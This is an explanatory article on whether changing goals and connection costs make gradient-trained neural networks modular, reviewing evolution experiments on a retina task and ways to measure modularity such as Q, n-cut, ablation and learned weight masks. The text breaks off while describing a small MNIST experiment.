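# Do changing goals and connection costs make gradient-trained neural networks modular?

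## The evolution experiments and what changes under gradient descent

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers using many simple units, which pass signals to one another over connections of varying strength. Some networks are modular, meaning that their units form groups that interact strongly within the group and weakly with the rest of the network. Researchers who simulated evolution by mutation and selection reported that modular networks appeared when goals kept changing but shared subtasks, and also when connections carried a cost. Most neural networks in use today are instead trained by gradient descent, and whether the same conditions make those networks modular has to be tested separately. The answer matters in practice because a modular network is easier to adapt (a change can stay inside one part) and easier for a person to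 understand.

"Modular" can describe a network's structure or its function. Structural modularity depends only on the connections and their weights, while functional modularity depends on what the parts do, which researchers can test, for example, by removing a part and seeing which tasks fail. A network can have clear clusters of connections that don't match any recognisable subtask.

### Units, weights and two ways of training

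A unit takes the numbers that arrive from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed curve. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used units with the output

y_j = tanh(20 · (Σ_i w_ij · y_i + b_j)),

where y_i is the signal from unit i, w_ij the weight of the connection from i to j, and b_j the bias. The tanh curve squeezes any total into the range from −1 to 1, and the factor of 20 makes it so steep that the unit behaves almost like a switch. A weight of zero is the same as no connection.

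An untrained network has random weights and gives useless answers. Training needs a number for how wrong the answers are, the loss L. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and then moves every weight a little way downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Repeat this many thousands of times and the loss usually becomes small. An algorithm called backpropagation supplies the slopes by working backwards from the output through the layers of units. Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in the textbook *Neuroevolution*, attribute much of deep learning's success to how efficiently it does so for every weight.

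Neuroevolution uses only a score for each network, so it also works where the loss has no usable slope. Risi and colleagues describe a simple version that starts with 100 random sets of weights. Each round, called a generation, tests every set on the task, keeps the best 20, and refills the population with 80 new sets. Each new set mixes the weights of two or more survivors (crossover) and then undergoes a few random changes (mutation).

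### The retina task

Most of the relevant evolution experiments used one small problem, a toy retina whose eight inputs form a grid 4 pixels wide and 2 high. Each half of the grid, left and right, may show an "object", meaning any pattern from a fixed list, and the two halves have slightly different lists. Under the goal "left AND right", the network should output true only if both halves contain an object. Under "left OR right", one object is enough. Each pixel is either on or off, so there are 256 possible pictures, and an experimenter can test a network on all of them.

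An engineer would build a left detector, a right detector and a small final stage. Suppose each detector sends +1 for an object and −1 for none, and the output unit adds these signals to its bias and outputs true when the total is zero or more. A bias of −1 then computes AND, since two objects give a total of +1 and one object gives −1. A bias of +1 computes OR, so switching between the two goals requires changing only the bias.

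Evolution with a fixed goal tends not to find this design. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists five earlier studies of modularity that used the retina task, and notes that evolved solutions tend to be non-modular even though evolution could benefit from the split. The task is a good test bed for modularity because modules would help and have an obvious form, but do not arise by default.

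### Alternating between two goals

The retina experiment goes back to Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon's *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005). They got non-modular networks when the goal was always "left AND right". They reported that alternating between AND and OR produced networks with one module for each side, plus a small final part that changed at every switch. Researchers now use the term modularly varying goals (MVG) for switching between goals that combine the same subtasks in different ways.

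Kashtan and Alon ran a companion experiment on logic circuits, and *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) gives typical results. When the goal was fixed at (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, evolution produced a non-modular circuit of 10 gates. When the goal switched every 20 generations between this formula and the same one with OR in place of AND, evolution produced a circuit of 11 gates in three modules, two for the XORs and one for the part that changed. A fixed penalty per gate would have favoured the smaller, non-modular circuit.

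According to Kashtan and colleagues, evolution under a fixed goal produces non-modular networks because non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually somewhat better. Even networks that start out modular do not stay that way, because so many mutations add a link between modules that at least one of them almost always raises fitness. When the goal switches repeatedly, a network that needs only a few mutations to meet the new goal has an advantage after each change, and modular networks can be of that kind.

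A later attempt to reproduce the retina result failed, but Clune and colleagues got modular networks when they alternated goals in their own version of the task. The effect was strong only when the goals changed fast enough.

### A version that already follows the slope

The 2009 paper also contains a model simple enough to solve by hand, in which the weights are continuous and climb the slope of fitness instead of mutating at random. The network is a matrix A that turns an input vector v into an output Av. With u as the desired output, and leaving out a constant, its fitness is

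F(A) = −ε · Σ a_ij² − |Av − u|².

The second term punishes wrong outputs. The first is a small charge on the size of the weights, with ε much less than 1.

In a simple example, a matrix maps two inputs to two outputs. Goal 1 is to map (1, 1) to (1, 1), and goal 2 is to map (1, −1) to (1, −1). The identity matrix meets both goals and is perfectly modular, because each output copies its own input. Under goal 1 alone, however, the best matrix mixes both inputs into both outputs. Any row whose two weights sum to 1 produces the correct output, and the row with the lowest connection cost is (½, ½). Using that row for both outputs gives a total cost of ε, compared with 2ε for the identity matrix.

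When the goals alternate, the first row moves towards the line a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 under goal 1 and towards the line a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1 under goal 2. It ends up close to where the lines cross, at (1, 0), which is the modular solution. The final approach takes a time of order 1, whereas with one fixed goal it takes a time of order 1/ε, because only the tiny cost term supplies a slope along the line. If the experimenter then holds one goal constant, the modules decay, also over a time of order 1/ε.

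This is effectively gradient descent, so following a slope does not in itself rule the effect out. But the model's setup favors the hypothesis. One matrix satisfies both goals, so fast switching amounts to training on their average, and training reaches the modular solution because it is the only one that satisfies both exactly. No retina network can satisfy both AND and OR without knowing which goal is in force, because the correct output for a picture with one object is false under AND and true under OR.

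Kashtan and colleagues did examine a case closer to this, with goals whose modular solutions differ slightly. The matrix became modular and then moved back and forth between two neighbouring solutions. When the goals were randomly chosen pairs with no solution in common, the matrix met neither goal. However, the model has no hidden layers, and its designers acknowledge that it lacks the many plateaus and local peaks of harder problems.

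### A fixed goal with a cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested whether modules could appear without goal switching. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on the fixed goal "left AND right". The networks had three hidden layers of at most 8, 4 and 2 units, and each weight was −2, −1, 1 or 2. Each of the two treatments had 50 trials. One treatment selected for performance alone, and the other also selected for low connection cost. By default, this cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the units placed to minimise that sum. Performance still took priority, because the cost entered into selection only 25 per cent of the time.

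They measured modularity with the Q score, which is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. For the adaptation rows below, they ran a follow-up experiment on networks that already performed perfectly on one goal. They switched the goal once and counted the generations until performance was perfect again.

| Result in Clune and colleagues | Performance only | With connection cost |
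|---|---|---|
| Median Q score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Median generations to adapt, AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt, OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

To find out why the connection cost worked, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. Networks with perfect performance appeared throughout this range, including many with high costs and low modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favor modularity. Among the low-cost perfect networks, those with lower costs tended to be more modular. In press materials for the paper, Clune compared the result to roads, which are dense within cities and sparse between them because long roads are expensive.

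The controls are good. Making mutations that delete connections ten times as likely as mutations that add them did not produce modules, and neither did a second objective made of random numbers. A connection cost based only on the number of connections gave much the same result as one based on their length. Modularity also rose when the experimenters shuffled the positions of the inputs, so the left-right layout of the pixels cannot fully explain the modularity. Combining a connection cost with alternating goals gave more modularity than either alone.

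The table shows that the left and right inputs did not end up in separate modules in 44 per cent of the trials with a connection cost, although Clune told reporters that with a cost "modules immediately appear". The cost also raised the Q score, though by less, on a task with no parts to separate (deciding whether any four pixels are on, which requires information from the whole retina). A higher Q score is therefore weak evidence that a network has divided into modules that match the parts of its task. Networks evolved under the cost may have adapted faster partly because they were smaller, since they had fewer units and connections and the cost stayed on after the switch.

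The form of the connection cost also matters. In the two-by-two example, the mixed matrix has four weights of size ½, whose squares add up to 1. The identity matrix has two weights of 1, whose squares add up to 2. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours the mixed matrix, but a penalty on the number of connections favours the modular identity matrix, because it has two connections instead of four.

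### Moving the experiments to gradient descent

Most of the design of these studies can stay the same under gradient descent. The task still needs subtasks that a network could handle separately. The experiment also needs a control group trained without the pressure being tested, and both groups need the same measure of modularity. In a switching experiment, the network's input must not reveal the current goal, because that would make the problem different and easier.

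The integer weights have to become continuous, because gradient descent changes weights in small steps. This change alone should do little harm, since Clune and colleagues found qualitatively the same results when they evolved real-valued weights. Other parts of their setup would stop gradient descent from working. The percentage of correct answers stays flat under tiny changes in the weights and then jumps, so a smooth loss must replace it. Their steep units cause the same problem, because the slope of tanh(20x) is below 10⁻¹⁵ when the total input is 1. A count of connections has no useful slope either. Mutation can delete a connection, whereas plain gradient descent shrinks a weight and seldom makes it exactly zero. A gradient version of the connection cost therefore has to penalize the size of weights, or remove weak ones in a separate step (pruning), and the measure of modularity has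 to account for the strength of connections as well as their presence.

The evolutionary algorithm of Clune and colleagues treated performance and connection cost as separate objectives and explored trade-offs between them. Gradient descent minimizes a single loss, so the experimenter must add the connection cost to it with a coefficient that sets how much the cost counts. A null result at one coefficient is weak evidence about what would happen at others.

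Gradient descent makes denser updates than evolution does. In Clune's setup, a new network differed from its parent in about two weights and one bias on average, sometimes with a connection added or removed, whereas a gradient step changes nearly every weight at once. After a switch from AND to OR, a mutation can change the output bias alone, and selection can keep the change if it works. Gradient descent changes that bias too, but the same step usually alters both detectors, which didn't need to change. Only experiments can show whether this gradually destroys modules or only disturbs them.

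Gradient descent also trains one network instead of a population. When the goal switches, a few of 1,000 varied networks may already be close to meeting the new one, and their descendants can take over within a few generations. A single network has to adapt from its current weights. Risi and colleagues make the general point that methods that improve one solution can get stuck at a local optimum, while a population can occupy several optima and combine what it finds there. One generation in Clune's study meant testing 1,000 networks on 256 pictures, so "switch every 20 generations" has no natural equivalent in gradient steps, and a fair test has to try several intervals.

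Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that, when mutations are very small, neuroevolution by random weight mutation is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. The noise disappears when averaged over many runs. Their simulations also showed the correspondence at finite mutation sizes, in both shallow and deep networks. The retina experiments are far from the small-mutation limit because their mutations change weights by whole units and add or remove connections in a single step. If gradient descent fails to build modules where evolution built them, these large changes and the large population are more likely causes than random mutation itself.

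## How modularity is measured in a trained network

To test whether goal switching or a connection cost makes networks more modular, researchers need a number they can compare between treatments. Structural and functional measures of the same network can disagree, so the result of an experiment can depend on which measure is used.

### Turning a network into a graph

A structural measure treats the network as a graph, which is a set of points joined by edges. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) makes each unit a point and gives each edge the absolute value of the connection's weight. It ignores the direction of the connections and leaves out the biases. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, it uses the filters' output channels as points and adds up the absolute weights linking each pair of channels.

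Let A_ij be the weight of the edge between units i and j, or zero if there is none. The degree of a unit, d_i, is the total weight of its edges, and T is the sum of all the degrees, which counts every edge twice. For a given division of the units into clusters,

Q = (1/T) · Σ (A_ij − d_i · d_j / T),

where the sum covers every i and j in the same cluster, including i = j. The term d_i · d_j / T is the weight one would expect between i and j after cutting every edge in half and rejoining the halves at random. Q is therefore the share of edge weight inside clusters, minus the share expected by chance.

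The normalized cut, or n-cut, uses the same graph but looks at the edges that leave each cluster:

n-cut = Σ_c cut(c) / vol(c),

where cut(c) is the weight of the edges leaving cluster c, and vol(c) is the sum of the degrees of its units. A modular network has a high Q and a low n-cut.

As an example, take six units that form two triangles, with a single edge joining one triangle to the other and every weight equal to 1. There are seven edges, so T = 14. If each triangle is a cluster, six of the seven edges lie inside clusters. Each triangle has half of all the edge ends, so chance alone would put ½ × ½ = ¼ of the edge weight inside each triangle, or ½ in total. This gives

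Q = 6/7 − 1/2 = 5/14 ≈ 0.357.

One edge leaves each triangle, and the degrees in each triangle add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so

n-cut = 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7 ≈ 0.286.

A worse division makes both scores worse. For example, moving one of the two linking units to the other triangle's cluster lowers Q to 0.122 and raises n-cut to 0.7.

Filan and colleagues also explain n-cut in terms of probability. If we pick a cluster at random, and then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the probability that the edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by the number of clusters, which is 1/7 in the example. N-cut therefore tends to grow with the number of clusters, and should be compared only between partitions with the same number. With 12 equal clusters and edges placed independently of them, n-cut would be about 11. The upper limit of Q also depends on the number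 of clusters. With g equal clusters, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two clusters.

A raw Q score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Even a random network has some division that scores above zero, and sparse random networks often have one that scores quite high. This is a problem for studies of connection costs, because a cost makes networks sparser and some of the rise in Q may come from sparsity alone. Kashtan and Alon, who ran the original retina experiment, dealt with this by normalizing:

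Q_m = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand).

Here Q_rand is the average Q of randomly rewired networks, and Q_max is the highest Q that a network with the same degrees can have. A random network then scores about 0 and the most modular one scores 1. The two triangles have a normalized Q of 1, because every other way of wiring six units with the same degrees gives a Q of 0.204 or less.

### Finding the clusters

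Both formulas score a given division of the network. Trying every division to find the one that scores best is impossible in a large network, so researchers use approximate methods. A common one, spectral clustering, gives each unit a position, placing strongly connected units close together, and then groups the units by position.

The positions come from the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where D is a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm looks for lists of numbers u, with one number per unit, that satisfy

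L u = λ D u.

Each solution u is an eigenvector, and its λ is an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue equals the sum of A_ij · (u_i − u_j)² over all edges, divided by the sum of d_i · u_i² over all units, so it is small when connected units have similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because giving every unit the same number makes every difference u_i − u_j zero.

In the two-triangle graph, the next eigenvalue is about 0.205. Its eigenvector has values of 1, 1 and 0.59 on one triangle's units and −1, −1 and −0.59 on the other's, so the signs alone separate the triangles. The two linking units have the values closer to zero. To find k clusters, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses each unit's k values as its coordinates, and groups units whose coordinates are close with the standard k-means method.

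The eigenvalues can also suggest how many clusters to look for. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) estimates the number of modules by counting the eigenvalues, in ascending order, that come before the largest gap. For the two triangles, the eigenvalues are about 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. The largest gap comes after the second, which correctly indicates two modules.

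Filan and colleagues set the number of clusters at 12 in their main experiments and also tried others. Most of their pruned digit classifiers looked significantly clustered when divided into 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but none did when divided into 2. A network can also get a very low n-cut by accident, when a few units become almost detached from the rest. This happened in some networks, and the researchers discarded those runs and trained again.

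### Comparing a network with shuffled copies

Training changes the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement. If it produces a few large weights and many tiny ones, an algorithm can easily find clusters by cutting only tiny weights, even when the large ones are in random places. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of each fully connected network, shuffled the weights within each layer of every copy, and calculated each copy's n-cut. Relative clusterability is how far the real network's n-cut is below those of its shuffled copies, measured, for example, in standard deviations.

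Absolute and relative measures of clusterability can disagree. Digit classifiers trained with an L1 penalty had a mean n-cut of 9.06, compared with 10.2 or more for untrained networks and an average of 6.50 for shuffled copies of the trained networks. Since a lower n-cut means a network is more clusterable, training had made these networks more clusterable, but their weights were arranged in a less clustered way than in the shuffled copies.

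Shuffling weights within layers also corrects a weakness of Q. The chance term in Q allows an edge between any two units, but a layered network connects only neighbouring layers. Pruned networks need a further control because ordinary shuffling also moves the zeros, which changes the wiring. Shuffling only the nonzero weights keeps the wiring fixed, so it tests whether the strengths of the remaining connections add to the clustering.

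### Why weights can mislead

Suppose two units in module A always have the same output, and a unit in module B receives one with weight 5 and the other with weight −5. The graph contains two heavy edges between the modules, with a total absolute weight of 10, but the signals cancel and the unit in B gets no net input from them. Leaving out the biases causes a similar problem, since a strongly negative bias can keep a unit inactive on every input while its connections still count in the graph.

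Rescaling a network's weights can change its graph without changing the function it computes. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output 10 times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then leaves the next layer's input unchanged. Suppose the unit takes its input from module A and sends its output to module B, and all its weights start at 1. After rescaling, its incoming edges have weight 10 and its outgoing edges 0.1, so it looks like a member of A, though scaling in the other direction would make it look like a member of B.

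If the loss rewarded low n-cut directly, gradient descent could lower n-cut by rescaling units. Filan and colleagues prevented this in an experiment that rewarded clusterability by rescaling the units after every step, so that the incoming weights and bias had the same overall size for every hidden unit. Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties also limit rescaling, because extreme rescaling increases the penalty. The graphs of two networks trained under different penalties may therefore differ partly because their units are scaled differently.

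### Removing parts and looking for damage

The most direct functional test is ablation, in which an experimenter sets the outputs of a group of units to zero and measures how well the network still performs each task. The strongest evidence of modularity is a double dissociation, in which removing one group hurts performance on task 1 but not task 2, and removing another group does the reverse. A drop on only one task is weaker evidence, because that task may be harder and more easily disturbed.

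An ablation experiment can fail to find modules because it removes the wrong things. Suppose one unit outputs s + t and another outputs s − t, where only task 1 uses s and only task 2 uses t. Removing either unit damages both tasks. But the two signals are still separate, because half the sum of the outputs is s and half the difference is t. Removing s from both units at once damages only task 1.

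Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested for this in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. Recurrent networks feed their units' activity back into the network at the next time step. The researchers focused on two tasks that share no computation, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They searched for two separable parts of the network's activity, first by sorting whole units into groups, then by allowing rotations that mix units, and finally by allowing more general linear mixtures. They then removed each part in turn on held-out data and scored the double dissociation, lowering the score when a removal also damaged the other task.

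| Parts removed, in Saha and colleagues | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units, chosen by their activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The two networks use different activation functions. In the tanh network, searching for a better grouping of whole units raised the score only to 0.08, so poor grouping does not explain the score of zero. The two tasks use largely separate directions in the population's activity, but not separate units. Such a network has no modules made of groups of units, although an experimenter can still damage one task and mostly spare the other. This is a serious limitation for evolution-style experiments that look only at units. But it should not count as support for the claim that gradient descent builds modular wiring, since every unit may be involved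 in both tasks.

### Learned weight masks

Ablation requires the experimenter to decide what to remove. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead used training to find the weights that a particular task needs. They freeze a trained network and give each weight w_i a mask value b_i, which is 1 to keep the weight and 0 to remove it. Each mask value has an adjustable number l_i behind it, and the probability of keeping the weight is

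σ(l_i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l_i)).

Each weight's probability starts at 0.9. Gradient descent then adjusts the l_i so that the masked network performs well on the chosen task, while a penalty, α · Σ l_i, pushes every l_i down. This removes weights that the task does not need. The weights whose probability ends above one half form the module for that task. The mask can only keep or remove weights, so it cannot retune the network by scaling them.

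The method works with weights instead of units because two tasks can use the same unit but different connections. As a check, inverting the mask removes exactly the weights that the first task needed, which should leave a second task intact if the two are separate.

Csordás and colleagues distinguished specialization, where different functions use different weights, from reuse, where a function needed in several places uses the same weights each time. They tested specialization with a network that could either add or multiply two numbers, using the same input and output units for both. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so the network had partly separated the operations. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, which accounts for some of the low overlap.

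In the reuse test, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The two sums had separate input and output units, but the operation and the range of numbers were the same, so an efficient solution would send both pairs through one adder. A network that calculates both sums at once cannot share an adder, so the researchers gave the feedforward network one pair at a time. They also tested an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers), which could handle the sums one after the other.

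| Accuracy in the double-addition test | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, mask trained on a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward, the same mask inverted | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, mask trained on a + b | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM, the same mask inverted | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 1 per cent. The weights that add the first pair are useless for the second, and removing them hardly affects it, so both networks had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depends more on whether tasks share inputs and outputs than on whether they involve the same operation. They suggest this is because reuse requires the network to bring data from different places to the shared module in the same format, and ordinary weights have to do this routing while also transforming the data.

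The same pattern appeared in a more realistic task, SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The researchers first trained the networks on examples of every kind, so the weights could solve the whole task. They then trained masks on a subset that included "jump" by itself but not in combination with other words. The masked networks performed much worse on the missing combinations. Some weights were therefore specific to those combinations, even though they follow the same rules as the other combinations.

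These results suggest that separation and reuse are distinct aspects of functional modularity. The double-addition networks were highly modular by any test of separation, but they lacked the reusable parts that make modular design attractive to engineers.

Masks can give misleading results because training one is a search over subnetworks, and the search may assemble a working subnetwork that the original network never used as a unit. Béna and Goodman (2021) point out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that masks can find high-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights. They checked that masks performed substantially better on their trained networks than on random ones, and any study that relies on masks needs this control. A newer approach, in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), builds masks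 from estimates of how sensitive the network's output is to each weight.

### Grouping units by what they respond to or what they affect

Q can be computed from any table of pairwise strengths, not only connection weights. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes Q for the same recurrent network both from its weights and from the correlations between its units' activities. The second version measures whether units with similar activity form groups, regardless of how they are connected.

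*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compares two ways to define units that "behave alike". Upstream similarity is based on what drives the units, such as whether their activities rise and fall together across inputs or whether they are sensitive to the same small changes in the input. Downstream similarity is based on what the units affect, such as whether small changes in their activity have similar effects on the output. One downstream measure uses the second derivative ∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j, where L is the loss and h_i is the activity of unit i. This derivative measures how much the effect of one unit's activity on the loss depends on the other unit's activity.

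The researchers trained more than 300 networks to classify MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. For each hidden layer and each measure of similarity, they searched for the division of units into clusters with the highest Q. Different upstream measures usually produced similar clusters, as did different downstream measures. But the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream clusters, even in wider and deeper networks. Training made the two slightly more similar, and much of the downstream structure was already present in untrained networks.

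Reading digits has no obvious subtasks, so networks trained on it may be a poor place to look for modules. The two kinds of cluster could overlap more on a task with separable parts, such as the retina problem. Even so, the result means that a study reporting "functional clusters" has to specify whether the units share causes or effects.

Redundant units can also produce a high Q. Lange and colleagues expected dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, to spread functions out and lower Q. Instead, dropout raised Q more than any other method they tried. It had made groups of units into near-copies of one another, presumably so that a copy could fill in when a unit was off. These copies cluster very well, so they raise Q even though a group of them isn't a component that solves part of a problem.

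### When structural modules specialize

Researchers could measure modularity from the weights alone if structure reliably determined function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether it does by fixing the structure in advance. They built networks from two recurrent modules of 25 units, each fully connected internally, and varied only the fraction p of possible connections between the modules.

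This design makes Q easy to calculate. With n units per module, there are 2n² connections inside the modules and 2pn² between them, so a share 1/(1 + p) lies inside. Chance accounts for one half, and therefore

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches its ceiling of 0.5 as the connections between them disappear.

Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and otherwise the other digit. In an ideal modular solution, each module classifies its own digit and needs to send the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

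Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They trained a separate small network to read each digit from one module's activity; they silenced a module and checked which digit became harder to identify; and they tested whether a module's activity stayed similar when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. Each method gives a score M(m, k) for how strongly module m is tied to digit k, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The specialization of a module is

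F_m = M(m, 0) − M(m, 1),

and the specialization of the whole network is |F_0 − F_1| / 2, which reaches 1 when each module handles a different digit and nothing of the other.

By all three measures, specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. In a network of this size, a Q of 0.4 corresponds to about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, far more than are needed to carry one bit. Modules can therefore have enough connections between them to mix their work even when Q is high relative to its maximum.

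Further experiments varied the task, the resources and the architecture:

- **Separability of the task.** When the two digits were often the same, the modules did not specialize. They specialized more strongly when the two modules received letters from separate sets, so that skill at one subtask was less useful for the other.
- **Resources.** Smaller modules and fewer connections between them both increased specialization. When both modules saw both digits, the size of the modules mattered most, and specialization appeared around the point where one module was too small to recognise both digits.
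- **Inputs and outputs.** Separate inputs strongly favoured specialization. So did a narrow layer between the modules and the output, and a shared output stage. With separate outputs, one module often learned to recognise both digits and make all the decisions.

Specialization also changed while a network was processing a single example. With many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate. When the images contained changing noise, so that each time step brought new information, specialization continued to fall. A single measurement at the last time step can therefore miss earlier specialization.

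The effect of matching digits may come partly from how specialization is measured. If the two digits are usually equal, a module's activity can predict both fairly well even if the module has recognised only its own. The main result does not depend on this, because Béna and Goodman found weak specialization at high Q in an environment they had designed to be separable.

These networks are small, the experimenters imposed the modules, and their measures would miss a functional group that cut across the two modules. The result refutes the general rule that structural modularity brings specialization, but it does not show how the two are related when a training pressure produces the structure. A pressure such as a connection cost might favour specialization for the same reason it favours sparse links. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues,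 2025) provides some evidence against relying on this. Adding a loss term that discouraged interaction between clusters made the clusters no more specialized by task than before, though the circuits were smaller.

### Shared information is not communication

Since modules are supposed to communicate little, a measure based on information seems more natural than one based on weights. The usual candidate is mutual information, the number of bits that the activity of one part reveals about the activity of another:

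I(B; C) = Σ P(b, c) · log₂ [P(b, c) / (P(b) · P(c))],

where P(b, c) is how often B has activity b while C has activity c, and the sum covers all combinations. It would correctly ignore two heavy connections that cancel. But it also counts information that both parts took from the input.

Two units can have the same mutual information whether or not they are connected. Suppose units B and C each copy an input that is on half the time. They have no connection to each other, but the state of one completely determines the state of the other, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If C instead copies B, all of C's information comes through B, and their mutual information is still 1 bit.

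Subtracting the information that both units share with the input does not help, because the input determines every activity in an ordinary trained network. Once the input is known, B's activity adds no information about C's, so the corrected score is zero in both networks, including the one in which B sends all its information to C.

An experimenter can distinguish the two networks with an intervention that sets B by tossing a coin, regardless of the input. C then follows the coin only in the second network, so the mutual information between the imposed values of B and the resulting activity of C is 1 bit in that network and 0 in the first. In a larger network, the experimenter has to choose which values to impose and how often, and some choices put the network into states that never occur in normal use. Ablation has the same problem because it always imposes a zero.

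### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Do the connections form clusters? | Q or n-cut |
| Are they more clustered than chance would make them? | Normalized Q or relative clusterability |
| Does each task depend on its own part of the network? | Ablation, of units and of directions in their activity |
| Do two tasks use the same weights? | Learned weight masks |
| Which units respond to the same features of the input? | Clusters by upstream similarity |
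| Which units have similar effects on the output? | Clusters by downstream similarity |
| Does one part send information to another? | Intervention on the first part's signals |

An experiment on changing goals or connection costs needs at least one structural and one functional measure of modularity. Relative clusterability is a safer structural measure than raw Q, because changing goals and connection costs also change how many weights are large. For a functional measure, an experimenter can use a task with known subtasks, such as the retina problem, then remove each cluster and check whether the network loses the left detector, the right detector or both.

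## Switching the goal during training without telling the network

Nobody appears to have published a direct gradient-descent version of the retina experiment, in which the input never indicates the current goal, so the network has to change its weights after every switch. The closest attempts use evolution, other tasks, or networks with special parts.

### A failed reproduction

In 2022 a team at the AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's retina result before moving on to modern networks. *Selection Theorems* (McDougall, 2022) collects the posts about the project, whose members included McDougall and Lucius Bushnaq. The team used an evolutionary algorithm, as in the original, so the result is not direct evidence about gradient descent. Their networks were equally non-modular under fixed and alternating goals. Changing the mutation rate, the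 population size or the rule for choosing parents made no difference.

The team chose parents by a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon had used, reasoning that a general effect should survive the change. They also skipped the logic-circuit experiment because the neural network was easier to program, so their failure does not bear on that half of the 2005 result. Since Clune and colleagues did get modules by alternating goals, the method seems to work in some evolutionary setups and to depend on details that nobody has identified.

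The team had expected modules to form because they reduce the number of weights that must change after the goal switches. Almost any weight in a tangled network might need to change, whereas the changes in a modular network can stay inside one module. If that module holds a tenth of the weights, the search has a tenth as many dimensions. Gradient descent could also benefit from this reduction, but it is unclear by how much. Close to a minimum, the time gradient descent needs depends on the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss. The team guessed, but said they were unsure, that this ratio grows somewhere between √D and D, where D is the number of weights.

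The team called a change of goal modular if one network does well on the first goal, another does well on the second, and the two differ only in the weights of a single module. A reader of the posts objected that large networks often need only a small share of their weights, perhaps 10 per cent, to do a task. Two unrelated solutions could then use the same 10 per cent while the idle weights stayed the same, so any pair of goals would count as a modular change. The team accepted the objection. A better definition would have to require that the unchanged weights help perform the task.

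### Goals that do not repeat

After the failure, the team noticed a gap in their argument. A modular network adapts easily to many changes, but a non-modular network might adapt just as easily to one particular change. If the experimenter keeps making the same switch, evolution may select networks tuned to it.

The retina task shows how this could happen. AND and OR both depend only on how many objects are in the picture. A network could therefore mix left and right pixels throughout its hidden layers, as long as the total arriving at the output unit tracks the number of objects. Changing the output bias would then switch it between the two goals, as in the modular design. If the goal then changes to "left AND NOT right", the modular network can meet it by reversing the sign of the right detector's output weight. The network that computes only the number of objects does not preserve which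 side each object is on, so it has to rebuild much of its wiring.

The team proposed randomly sampled MVG as a remedy. Each new goal comes from a large set of goals with the same subtasks, so that no particular switch is repeated. In the version they suggested for gradient descent, a network would see two handwritten digits, x and y, and have to output ax + by, where a and b change from time to time and never appear in the input. They also offered another explanation for their result: their algorithm might have been unable to find modular solutions under any goals, a problem that randomly sampled MVG would not fix.

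One reader ran a small experiment along these lines. Each image showed two MNIST digits, x and y, side by side, and the networks had two units in the layer before the output. The control networks trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) to output x + y. The other networks trained to output ax + by, where a and b were random nonzero whole numbers from −8 to 8 that changed every 10 epochs. Both were 1 for the last 10 epochs, so all the networks finished on the same goal. Each run drew nine of the 256 possible pairs of a and b, so repeats were unlikely.

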